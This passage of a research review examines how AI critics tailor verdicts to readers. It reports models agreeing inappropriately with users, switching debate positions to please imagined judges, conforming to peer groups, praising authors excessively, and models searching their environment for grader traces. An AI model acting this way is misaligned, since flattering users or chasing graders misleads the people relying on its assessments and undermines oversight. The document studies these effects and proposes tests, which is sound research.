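Sharma and colleagues did an early analysis of whether human raters favour agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used these comparisons to predict people's choices. It predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

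No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the example above is near the top of the range. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. The analysis adjusted for GPT-4's assessment of each answer's truthfulness, but did not separate correct user beliefs from incorrect ones.

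Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) make that separation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade answers from three datasets of human preferences on a seven-point scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model also judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

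| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall tilt towards agreement is weak, and in all three collections the two answers were most often equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, so part of what Sharma and colleagues found was probably agreement with users who were right. A model trained on such data may still learn to agree with users in general, because it is rewarded for agreeing with those who are right.

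Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, shows the opposite pattern, with the strongest preference for agreement on invalid moral claims. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, because they share the mistake in the prompt. The figure of 23.4 fits this conjecture, but the three collections also differ in their questions and instructions, and the overall tilt toward agreement was no larger in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF.

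The way a model disagrees also affects its reward. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and used the reward model that helped train Claude 2 to compare persuasive endorsements of them with corrections. The reward model preferred the endorsement to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement in 45% of comparisons. The test favored the endorsements, since each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Even so, preference training seems to discourage a critic from telling the professor that the study is unconvincing without explaining why.

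Developers also use model judges in place of human raters, and well-meant instructions can bias these judges too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the request had not mentioned agreement. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well under each set of criteria. It agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria rewarded the opposite of each value. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The risk therefore depends on how a particular set of criteria defines kindness, and the effect in this experiment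 was modest.

### Knowing more about the reader

Many assistants store a profile of the user, so a reader's opinion often reaches the model along with other information about them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of such profiles on 14 models with 3,298 messages, each written to draw agreement from a particular invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The message already contained the user's opinion, so the increase came from the information about who held it. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

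The effect was weaker when a long, unrelated conversation about science separated the profile from the message. Inappropriate agreement was then only 2.4 points higher than without a profile. A remark about the professor may therefore affect the critique more when it comes immediately before the breathing abstract than when it comes much earlier in the conversation.

The models' agreement also depended on how open the writer seemed to disagreement. When given no profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from writers who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from writers who seemed open to it. An author who sounds certain may thus receive fewer objections than one who sounds curious. The people and messages in this experiment were artificial, so the percentages do not measure how often models agree inappropriately in ordinary use.

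### Choosing a side to suit a judge

A model can adapt to a reader more drastically by changing the position it argues for. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They used AI debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

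The researchers first established each model's prior view. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, requesting a clear position, and recorded each model's most common answer. They then reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its position, which left 145 questions.

Next, they told each model that it had to convince a judge, and let it choose which side to defend. In one condition the prompt described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model's prior view. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution would face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. In the other, the prompt did not describe the judge. Models often abandoned their prior view when the judge was likely to disagree with it, but rarely when they knew nothing about the judge. If the description had made no difference, a gap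 this large would arise less than once in 10,000 experiments.

The pattern appeared both in debates and in *consultancy*, where a model argues its case without an opponent and answers the judge's questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

This resembles conformity in people, but it is less surprising because the models were instructed to win, and defending what the judge already believes is an obvious way to do that. Carro and colleagues did not ask the models for their own opinions again afterwards, so the result shows a change of strategy but not whether the models would also have answered a neutral question differently. Tetlock's participants, by contrast, presented the opinions they gave as their own. The professor's critic is somewhere in between, because its task is to assess the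 study but it may treat the professor's approval as part of that task.

The hostile judge existed only in the debaters' prompts. The model that judged the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned role and was instructed to remain objective. So the debaters were adapting to an imagined audience, and they did better with the actual judge when they defended their own prior view.

### Persuasive arguments and polished ones

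That advantage held for all four models, in both debate and consultancy. Each debater spoke three times, using about 200 words per turn. In one version of the debate, the researchers had every model argue both sides of each question, so that no model could do well just by being assigned the easier side. Arguments that matched a model's prior view still persuaded the judge more often than arguments against it.

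Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its prior view and one against, without telling GPT-5 which was which. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the prior view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though these arguments were less persuasive.

Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold takes more effort, as lying does in people, and leads to more elaborate arguments, though they are unsure that this carries over to AI. A simpler possible explanation for the difference in persuasion is that the judge shared the debaters' prior views and favoured those positions whoever defended them. It chose the same side of a question in 78% of consultancies and about 85% of debates, although the speakers varied. Choosing at random would give about 64% and 60% respectively,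 because one side would come out ahead by chance.

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues) shows that such a bias is realistic. Model judges in its experiments scored a bare assertion that matched their trained beliefs above a well-crafted argument against it, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. This bias could explain why arguments for the prior view won, but not why GPT-5 preferred the others, since a judge with the same bias should have marked them down. Perhaps an unpopular position needs more evidence and clearer reasoning to be defensible at all. To test this, researchers could ask two models with opposite prior views on a position to defend it.

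Under either explanation, a reader can't rely on polish to detect that a model has changed its position to suit its audience. If a model privately rates the breathing study 3 out of 10 but defends it when writing for the professor, the defence may be clearer and cite more evidence than an honest critique would, so someone grading the two texts for depth might prefer the dishonest one.

### The answers of peers

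Prompts can also include other critics' verdicts, such as "Three reviewers have already judged the study sound." These reviewers are the critic's peers, and the critique doesn't need to please them. Unlike the professor's hopes, their verdicts may be evidence about the study.

Suppose the critic and three reviewers judge a study independently, and each is right 70% of the time. If the critic thinks the study is unsound and all three reviewers think it is sound, the chance that the critic is right falls from 70% to about 16%, so it would be sensible for the critic to change its mind. The case for doing so is much weaker if the reviewers are copies of one model, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. An experiment on conformity therefore needs to vary something about the peers that is unrelated to whether they are right.

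Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, did this by giving peers group labels. They asked 12 models questions with one correct answer, from comparing the lengths of lines to logic puzzles. Before answering, each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. When groups weren't mentioned, models switched from the answer they gave alone to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time. The average would be about 11% without Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that conformed 40.8% of the time.

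In one version of the experiment, the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" without explaining what the group was. Conformity rose to 16.4% when the mistaken peers were also in Group Blue and fell to 4.2% when they were in Group Green. The labels carried no information about the peers' competence, so the difference can't come from weighing evidence. People show a similar but much larger effect. Soffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Abrams and colleagues (1990) in which conformity to an obviously wrong answer was 32% without groups, 58% when the peers belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when they belonged to an opposing group.

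Labels that describe real differences gave mixed results. Models followed a wrong majority 17.4% of the time when it was labelled as AI assistants and 11.8% of the time when it was labelled as humans. The rate for humans was not reliably different from the rate without labels. This may reflect training to defer to people, or models may already assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human.

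The researchers then added a peer who gave the correct answer. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, one such ally cut conformity in people from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, the effect depended on which groups the ally and the majority belonged to. These are the average percentages of conformity across the three kinds of group (colours, AI or human, and model family):

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own group | Correct ally from the other group |
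|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| From the other group | 7.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

Soffer and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow their own group's mistake when an outsider gave the correct answer. If this carries over to critique, showing a model one dissenting review from a rival group could make it more likely to adopt its own group's wrong verdict. But the study tested only questions with a single correct answer, and a critique usually involves several judgments of degree.

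Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, used a task with more room for judgment. They asked six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill the gap in a sentence such as "the soup at the small roadside café was surprisingly ______". They had each model answer a hundred times to see which words it treated as plausible. Each model then chose from four options, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the same word.

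When ten participants favoured a word the model sometimes wrote unprompted, the model's use of that word rose by 49 percentage points on average. The rise was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For a word the model had never written but which was close in meaning to its favourite, the average rise was 30 points. For a word with a quite different meaning, it was zero. Even one participant could raise a model's use of a word it already used by 22 points, and going from five participants to ten added little.

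Switching between two reasonable words for the same gap isn't necessarily an error, but the pattern suggests where peers could sway a critic. They probably couldn't persuade a model that the breathing study assigned its students at random, because the abstract plainly describes volunteers. They might well persuade it to call the missing comparison of earlier marks a "limitation" instead of a "serious flaw". Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that someone could exploit this by leading a model away from its own answer in a series of small, plausible steps.

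### Thinking before answering

Soffer and colleagues repeated their experiment with an instruction to reason before answering. Conformity to a wrong majority without group labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Group membership also lost most of its effect. Conformity was 8.1% when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6% when it came from another, and neither differed reliably from the 6.7% without labels. Only the arbitrary colours still had a small effect.

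This is the opposite of the 1989 experiment, where people shifted towards their partner only if they had written down their thoughts first. The kind of question may account for the difference. A model that reasons through a logic puzzle can discover that the majority is wrong, and Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning also made the models better at the tasks. But reasoning won't reveal the correct opinion on capital punishment, so the extra thought can go into finding reasons to agree.

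The two experiments also applied different kinds of pressure. Tetlock's participants expected to talk with the person whose views they knew, whereas the models had only read some answers and did not have to justify their own to anyone. Carro and colleagues' debates are closer to Tetlock's situation in this respect. One of their four models, o3, reasons before it answers, and it too switched sides more often when it had information that the judge disagreed. This is slight evidence that reasoning does not always protect against such pressure.

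A critique involves both facts the model can check and matters of judgment. Reasoning should help a model notice that the breathing abstract never compares the students' earlier marks, whatever the professor believes, because the model can check this against the text. How many points to deduct for the omission is a matter of judgment, and a model that reasons about it with the professor in mind may simply find better reasons for leniency. A direct test would vary both the reader's stated view and whether the model is told to reason, and would score the flaws the model finds separately from its verdict. We can't tell from the results so far how much of the benefit on puzzles would carry over to critique.

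### Wording, selection and verdict

Adapting a critique to its reader may simply be good communication, depending on what the critic changes. A doctor can explain a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague without being sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis of raters lends this view some support, since people often favoured agreement most where the user was right.

Changing the *wording* is usually harmless. For the enthusiastic professor, a critic might write, "Breathing exercises may well help, but this comparison can't show it, because the volunteers may already have been stronger students." For a sceptic, the critic might write, "The comparison proves nothing, because the students chose their own group." Both readers learn the same fact and can draw the same conclusion. On Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scale, a soft challenge is more agreeable than a strong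 one, but neither has to count as inappropriate agreement. Softer wording does harm when it is so gentle that the reader misses the point. "It might be interesting to learn more about the two groups" would leave the professor as confident in the study as before.

Changing which points to include is harder to judge. A statistician doesn't need an explanation of why volunteers make a poor comparison group, and someone who only wants to improve the prose may not need the objection. Both omissions are based on what the reader knows or needs. But leaving out the objection because the professor would dislike it removes the information that would change the professor's mind. People who already believe in breathing exercises are also less likely to have thought of the objection themselves, so communicating well with the professor would often mean giving more space to the case against the exercises.

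Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scale has a separate grade for omission, between a neutral answer and implicit validation. The measure counts only answers that failed to challenge a claim when they should have, so the effect of user profiles can't be dismissed as a matter of tone.

A critic needs an even better reason to change its *verdict* for a different reader. If it gives the study 3 out of 10 for a sceptic and 6 for the professor, at least one score is wrong, unless the two readers are asking different questions. For example, the study could be good enough to justify trying a free exercise in one class, but far too weak to justify recommending it to every university. The critic may then give two answers, provided it makes clear which question each one addresses. The professor might also know of a well-run trial in which breathing exercises raised marks. That would be a reason to think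 better of breathing exercises, but this study would still deserve a 3 because it compared volunteers with everyone else.

Carro and colleagues' debaters changed their verdict by openly arguing for the other side. Anyone who knew the rules of the debate could allow for that, but the professor has no warning that the verdict may have changed.

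## Critique for a reader whose views are unknown

Suppose the user leaves the professor out and writes, "Someone will read your critique of this abstract and ask you to justify it." The prompt now mentions a reader without indicating what that reader thinks about breathing exercises. This kind of uncertainty led people to think in more complex ways, provided they had not yet taken a position. No published experiment appears to have run Tetlock's full design on language models, so the case for expecting the same from a model rests on an analogy with people and a few experiments that tested something related.

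### Does the human explanation apply to a model?

Tetlock's explanation assumes that careful thought takes effort, and that the lecturer who has to discuss the breathing study with a colleague wants the colleague's approval but can't tell which opinion would earn it. If careful thought took no effort, the lecturer would have weighed both sides already, and if approval didn't matter, they could ignore the colleague.

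Training can discourage a model from writing at length, even though it doesn't get tired. *SmartThinker* (2026) describes a training method that estimates the best reasoning length for each question and makes length part of the reward. A model trained this way could learn to stop checking a paper once further checks rarely helped, much as a busy lecturer does.

For the analogy to work, a remark about a reader would also have to make the model check more. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tried a more direct method, switching two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, between low, medium and high reasoning effort on six kinds of problem. The setting barely changed how much the models wrote while reasoning about arithmetic, and changed it only modestly on the other tasks. Yet the models wrote more on problems that take people longer. Hu and Wang infer that training fixes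 how a model spreads its reasoning over problems, and that the setting only caps the total.

The wording of a prompt may have more influence. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave the smaller of these models arithmetic and calendar problems, with a prompt that praised either caution or confident, concise answers. The model's hidden reasoning was about 550 characters longer when the prompt praised caution, although part of that gap may come from the word "concise". Longer reasoning isn't always better. *SmartThinker* cites research in which accuracy rose with reasoning length up to a point and then fell.

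Preference training gives models a clearer counterpart to the wish for approval. There is some evidence that this wish matters in people. Among participants who faced an unknown audience before taking a position, Tetlock and colleagues found that the more socially anxious wrote more complex thoughts, with a correlation of 0.38. This comes from about 40 people, and most of the other personality predictions failed. Some models look for clues about what will earn approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that models from the line that produced OpenAI's o3 searched their computer environment for traces of the grader in a quarter to a third of the samples on one group of tests, and did so more often late in training than early on.

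However, a grader and a colleague with questions create different incentives. Raters in preference training don't usually cross-examine the model, so a critique isn't penalized for missing an objection that the rater also misses. The lecturer can't count on such a gap going unnoticed, because the colleague has a whole conversation in which to find it.

Tetlock and colleagues thought this distinction mattered for people too, and contrasted their method with experiments in which people expected only to pass on their views to someone who knew nothing about the subject. That expectation made people more likely to attribute others' behaviour to character and overlook situational pressures. Expecting to justify a judgment had the opposite effect. Expecting to be read is therefore a poor substitute for expecting to justify a judgment, even though both leave the reader's views open.

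The third assumption, that no safe position is visible, is the hardest to apply to models, because a model may settle on one anyway. OpenAI gives the example of a safety test in which a model should refuse dangerous instructions. The model can correctly recognise the test and still conclude that it rewards following every instruction. In that case, uncertainty about the evaluator leads to a confident wrong guess, with no sign of preparing for several possibilities.

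Another argument for transfer doesn't depend on these assumptions. People often write for critics they can't identify. Theses, grant applications and papers sent to anonymous referees regularly raise an objection and answer it. A prompt that mentions an unidentified questioner resembles the setting of such documents, so a model that has learned to continue them may write "One could object that..." even if it has no counterpart to effort or approval.

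This may not improve a critique much, because finished documents show only the objections their authors could answer. An author who realised that self-selection ruined the breathing study would have dropped the claim or never submitted the paper, so readers would not see the objection. The model's training data therefore contains much more answered criticism than reasoning that led people to abandon a claim.

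### The default reader

The main rival prediction is that a model given no information about its reader writes for a default one, such as a user who hopes for approval or the average rater from its training. If so, the critique would still be tailored to a particular kind of reader, even though the user hadn't specified one.

Tetlock and colleagues considered a similar possibility for people. Participants who didn't know their partner's politics might have moved to the middle of the opinion scale, which avoids sharp disagreement and takes little thought. If they all moved the same fraction of the way to the midpoint, the averages imply that fraction was only about 15%. Their private notes also became more mixed, with the share of thoughts on the dominant side falling from 82% to 75%. So some participants may have moved to the middle to avoid disagreement or effort, but that can't explain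 the whole effect.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of the reader models assume by default, in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They showed models messages from several collections and asked for the three most likely descriptions of the person writing. For messages about personal conflicts and dilemmas, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". For ordinary chatbot requests, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing. The default therefore depends on the kind of request, and none of the collections consisted of requests for critique. "I've worked on this for months, what do you think?" may resemble a personal message more than "Review this abstract" does.

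Cheng and colleagues trace the bias to training on conversations between people. They used posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. When participants read the posts as questions to other people, they thought 68% mainly sought comfort or reassurance. When participants imagined asking an AI the same questions, only 54% of answers chose comfort or reassurance. The models' assumptions were closer to the first result. If the same holds for critique, the reader a model assumes by default wants more reassurance than the actual user does.

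Having a model assume that an unknown reader wants an objective assessment might not improve its critique much, and could make it less committal. Cheng and colleagues found patterns of internal activity in two Llama models that tracked the models' assumptions about the user, then strengthened or weakened these patterns while the models wrote. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support made the answers more validating, as expected, but strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made them more hedged and vague. One explanation they offer is that less objective answers are more opinionated, and so more direct. The patterns may also capture related features of language, so this evidence is only suggestive.

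A model's default assumptions about its reader can also be hostile. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. The texts covered the same 1,625 situations for every copy but gave the users different motives. The copy trained on exploitative users inferred bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. It was also the least sycophantic copy. Suspicion of the reader may therefore reduce flattery, though the experiment doesn't show that it improves a critic's judgment.

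Carro and colleagues' debaters rarely abandoned their prior view when the prompt didn't describe the judge. This result is inconclusive because the debaters may have assumed a judge who agreed with them, or no particular judge.

### Self-criticism, hedging and approval

A critic who has anticipated objections might write this about the breathing study:

> The students chose their own group, so the 6-point gap may only show that stronger students volunteered. It is also possible that anxious students, who would normally do worse, were the most likely to volunteer, but the abstract gives no earlier marks to check this. If the two groups had similar marks before, I would withdraw most of this objection. As it stands, my score is 3 out of 10.

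A critic who retreats to the middle might write:

> The findings could be seen as promising or preliminary. There may be limitations in how the groups were compared, although these might not affect the overall result. Reasonable readers could differ on how much weight to give the study. I rate it 5 out of 10.

And a critic writing for an approving user might write:

> This is a clear, practical study with an encouraging result. To make it even stronger, you could include more courses and say a little more about how you recruited the students. I'd give it a 7 out of 10.

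The second critique is modest and mentions two sides, so it is easy to mistake for the first. It would probably score a 2 or 3 for integrative complexity under the 1989 coding rules. But without its qualifications, it makes almost no claim about the study. The first critique names the fact that would change its verdict, so the author can look it up.

Hedging has some value for calibration. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, the model hedged in 3 or 4 of 24 answers when the prompt praised caution and in 1 of 24 when it praised confidence. With the caution prompt, it also made half as many confident mistakes. It got 19 answers right instead of 16 at high reasoning effort, but the number was the same for both prompts at medium effort. A warning that an answer may be wrong helps someone relying on it, but an author looking for a paper's flaws needs the critic to say which part is doubtful and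 why.

### Debates under observation

The closest thing to an experiment on unknown audiences is *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026). The researchers ran 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence is conscious, each between four copies of GPT-5.2 that exchanged messages over ten rounds. The instructions differed only in a notice about who was watching, and each of the five notices was used in 20 debates. They measured vocabulary variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and compared the last round with the first.

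| Notice to the debaters | Rise in vocabulary variety | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers monitor and evaluate you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are monitored and evaluated, by observers the notice doesn't identify | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An AI system monitors and evaluates you, and no humans observe | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody monitors you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are the audience but don't monitor you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

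The second notice comes closest to an unknown reader. Debaters who received it increased their vocabulary variety by 3.6 points more than unmonitored debaters, but this difference was not statistically significant. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only debaters evaluated by researchers and those with a passive audience differed reliably from each other. Debaters with a passive audience also wrote longer messages than every other group. This effect was statistically much clearer but small, at about 3%, or roughly six words per message.

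The researchers also report a second run with nearly identical results. For three of its four notices, the average rise matched the first run's to a tenth of a percentage point. Debates varied so much that independent runs of this size should typically differ by one or two points. The two runs may therefore share data, in which case the second adds little evidence.

Even a large and reliable rise in vocabulary variety would be weak evidence of greater rigor. A good critique of the breathing study has to keep returning to the volunteers and their earlier marks, and that repetition lowers the variety score. Naming ten unrelated statistical problems in passing would raise it. The score also falls as texts get longer, because common words recur, so it can rise just because debaters write less in the last round. Length is also a poor measure of rigor, as the padded peer reviews showed.

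The researchers partly concede this. They write that greater variety doesn't mean better arguments, and when they read the debates, they found the same philosophical positions at a similar level of sophistication under every notice. Only the presentation changed. Monitored debaters used more numbered lists, bold headings and parallel sentences, while unmonitored ones wrote more continuous prose. This looks more like an effort to present well to an observer than like thinking of new objections.

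The design also differs from Tetlock's in ways that limit the comparison. None of the notices said that the debaters would have to justify their views to the observers. The notices for the monitored groups did say that the evaluation covered the debaters' "ethical alignment" and how they represented their own nature, which is a fairly strong hint about what the observers cared about. Every debate also came with some notice, so the experiment can't show how GPT-5.2 writes when nobody mentions observation.

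Ahmed and colleagues had correct answers to check against. In one comparison, they gave the model 24 problems under two prompts. In the first, they told the model that someone would review its reasoning and asked it to show its steps. In the second, they asked for only the final answer, as briefly as possible. The model's reasoning was 1,100 to 1,300 characters longer with the first prompt. It also solved one fewer problem with that prompt at medium effort and two more at high effort, but these differences could easily be chance. Most of the extra length may come from the request for steps, so the effect of mentioning a reviewer remains unknown.

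Telling models that a grader will assess their response can make them less willing to answer harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 35 models on HarmBench, a collection of such requests, and found that adding "a grader will assess your response" reduced compliance by about 5 percentage points on average. Adding "this is a real situation" had a similar effect, so the reduction doesn't seem to depend on a grader. A critic can also become more cautious about answering without noticing any more flaws.

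### A direct test

A proper test would give models the same papers under four conditions. In the unknown-reader condition, the prompt would say, before presenting the paper, that another person will ask the model to explain and justify its critique. The sympathetic-reader condition would add that this person believes in the treatment the paper recommends, and the hostile-reader condition would add that they think the treatment is worthless. The reader's opinion concerns the treatment rather than the paper because the model could take a remark about the paper's quality as evidence.

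The no-reader condition is harder to design because the user always reads the reply. Its prompt should replace the reader cue with a sentence of similar length that mentions no reader, such as "This abstract comes from a collection on study skills." *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared the bare statement "The answer is X" with the same statement attributed to named people or experts and, as its title indicates, most of the conformity appeared without any speaker. Similarly, an apparent effect of a reader cue could come from adding any sentence to the prompt.

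Half of the critiques would come before the score and half after it. The main comparison should use models with reasoning switched off, because a model that reasons first has weighed the paper before it gives a score, whichever order is used. Researchers could then repeat the test with reasoning on.

Each paper would appear in two versions, one sound and one with a planted flaw, so the test also counts false alarms. The flaws must be moderately hard to find. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), model reviewers missed verified errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that nobody had supplied. A pilot should check the difficulty, because a reader cue can't noticeably lower a catch rate near zero or raise one near 100%. With a catch rate near 50%, about 390 flawed papers per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. Using the same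 papers in every condition should reduce that number.

The scorers should see only the critique, and all critiques should have the same word limit. The scorers would count flaws, false alarms, and the objections that the critic raises against its own points and then answers using the paper. Software can estimate integrative complexity, as *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) did for forecasters' explanations. That paper reports that earlier studies had linked such scores to accuracy. Hedging needs its own category, which could follow the classifier in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). That classifier separates answers that defend a middle position from answers that list both sides and adopt neither.

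The competing explanations predict different results when the critique comes first. The table compares the unknown reader with no reader.

| Explanation | Flaws caught | False alarms | Scores of flawed papers | Scores of sound papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive self-criticism | More | No more | Lower | About the same |
| Retreat to the middle | No more | No more | Higher | Lower |
| Approving default reader | No more | No more | Same or higher | Same or higher |
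| Critical default reader | More | More | Lower | Lower |

Counting flaws alone would be misleading, because a model that agrees with a hostile reader will find fault with flawed papers and look rigorous. Its bias would be visible only in how it treats the sound versions. The words "ask you to justify" may also suggest a sceptic, in which case the model would treat the unknown reader as hostile. This would be the likely reason if the results for the unknown and hostile readers were indistinguishable.

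Tetlock's pattern would hold for AI critique if critiques written for the unknown reader distinguished flawed papers from sound ones better than critiques in the other three conditions did, and if this advantage disappeared or reversed when the score came first. Verdicts written for the two known readers should also shift towards those readers' views. If the advantage were equally large whether the score came first or last, writing for an unknown reader would improve critique, but for a different reason than the one Tetlock proposed.

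The effect would not transfer to a reader whose views are unknown if specifying that reader only made critiques longer or more hedged. It would also fail to transfer if, across several model families, the share of flaws caught stayed within a small margin, say 5 percentage points, of the share caught with no reader specified. Researchers should set that margin in advance and test enough papers to rule out a larger difference, because a small experiment that found no significant difference would not settle the question.

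## Critique of work whose author is named

The author is usually the first person to read a critique, and a critic can guess which verdict the author hopes for. Tetlock had to tell his participants whether their partner was liberal or conservative, but "I wrote this" above the breathing abstract already suggests what the reader would like to hear. Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helps under certain conditions. Authors meet one of these, because they know the work well and are hard to bluff, but they often fail another, because many would prefer a favourable judgment to an accurate one. Some authors also have a reputation that could sway the critic regardless of the work's quality.

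"I wrote this" is an *ownership* cue, which indicates that the author will read the reply and has a stake in it. "I like this" is an *attitude* cue, which gives the reader's opinion of the work, whoever wrote it. "The author is a professor at Harvard" is an *identity* cue, which describes someone who may never see the critique. Ownership and attitude are poor evidence of whether a study is sound. Identity can be better evidence, because a well-run laboratory may be more likely to have made checks that the paper doesn't mention. But the students in the breathing study chose their own group, regardless of the author's affiliation.

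### Ownership and attitude

In their feedback experiment, Sharma and colleagues had simulated users say that they liked or disliked a text, and also tested the remarks "I wrote the argument" and "I did not write the argument". The researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate the arguments and asked it to include a logical error in each one. For each remark, they calculated how often the feedback was more positive than feedback on the same text without the remark. A remark with no effect should score about 50%, because two replies to the same request differ by chance.

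Feedback was more positive when users said they had written the text or said they liked it. However, the researchers' summary score counted "I wrote" as approval and "I did not write" as disapproval, so it can't separate the effect of claiming authorship from the effect of expressing an opinion.

One pair of replies shows that such remarks could change more than the tone. The user asked Claude 2 about an argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours, a correct premise. Claude 2 confirmed the premise when the user said they liked the argument, but denied it and called the argument flawed when the user said they disliked it. Sharma and colleagues compared only how positive the replies were, not how often a remark made a model invent an objection or miss a planted error.

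A model that isn't swayed by the user's opinion of a work may still be swayed by whose work it is. *Syco-bench*, a set of four tests for flattery and deference, measures separately how far a model adopts the user's position and how far it favours an idea credited to the user over one credited to someone else. Models' scores varied considerably on each test, but scores on different tests were generally only weakly related.

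Part of the effect of ownership may come from replying to the author. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged online posts independently and in replies to the people who wrote them. On posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, every model's judgments differed significantly between the two settings, and the replies were generally more agreeable or less committal. On posts defending unpopular opinions, Claude and GPT-4o softened least, but they still moved from disagreement to partial agreement at rates of 17.6% and 13.2%. An author who asks for feedback may therefore get a milder verdict than an editor who asks the same model for an assessment, though posts about personal conduct probably invite more tact than a paper does.

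How often a model praises users excessively also depends on the subject. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its moral reasoning responses. Most of this praise was for the user's answer rather than their intelligence or effort, so it is easy to mistake for part of the assessment. In a critique of the breathing abstract, the user's authorship may therefore inflate remarks about the study's importance more than it hides the missing comparison of earlier marks.

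### Prestige and names

The best-known figure on author identity comes from *AGENTREVIEW* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which simulated a scientific conference using language models as the reviewers, as the authors and as the area chairs who decide which papers to accept. The papers were 523 real submissions to ICLR. The researchers gave the reviewers no names but told them that certain papers had renowned and highly accomplished authors. When all three reviewers were told this for 10% of the papers, 27.7% of the decisions changed.

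Fame can't easily account for all of these changes. The simulation had a fixed acceptance rate of 32%, so each paper that gained a place displaced another. Even if fame moved all of the 10% from rejection to acceptance, only about 20% of decisions would change. The rest probably reflects how easily the simulation's decisions shifted for any reason. Describing a reviewer as responsible changed about 27% of them, and leaving out the authors' replies and the reviewers' discussion changed about 14%.

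Fame did seem to matter for weaker papers. Among papers the real conference had rejected, Jin and colleagues compared those accepted with and without information about the authors. They measured the overlap on a scale from 0 (no papers in common) to 1 (the same papers). It was 0.364 when one reviewer knew about the authors, 0.154 when two did and 0.008 when all three did. Acceptances of stronger papers changed much less.

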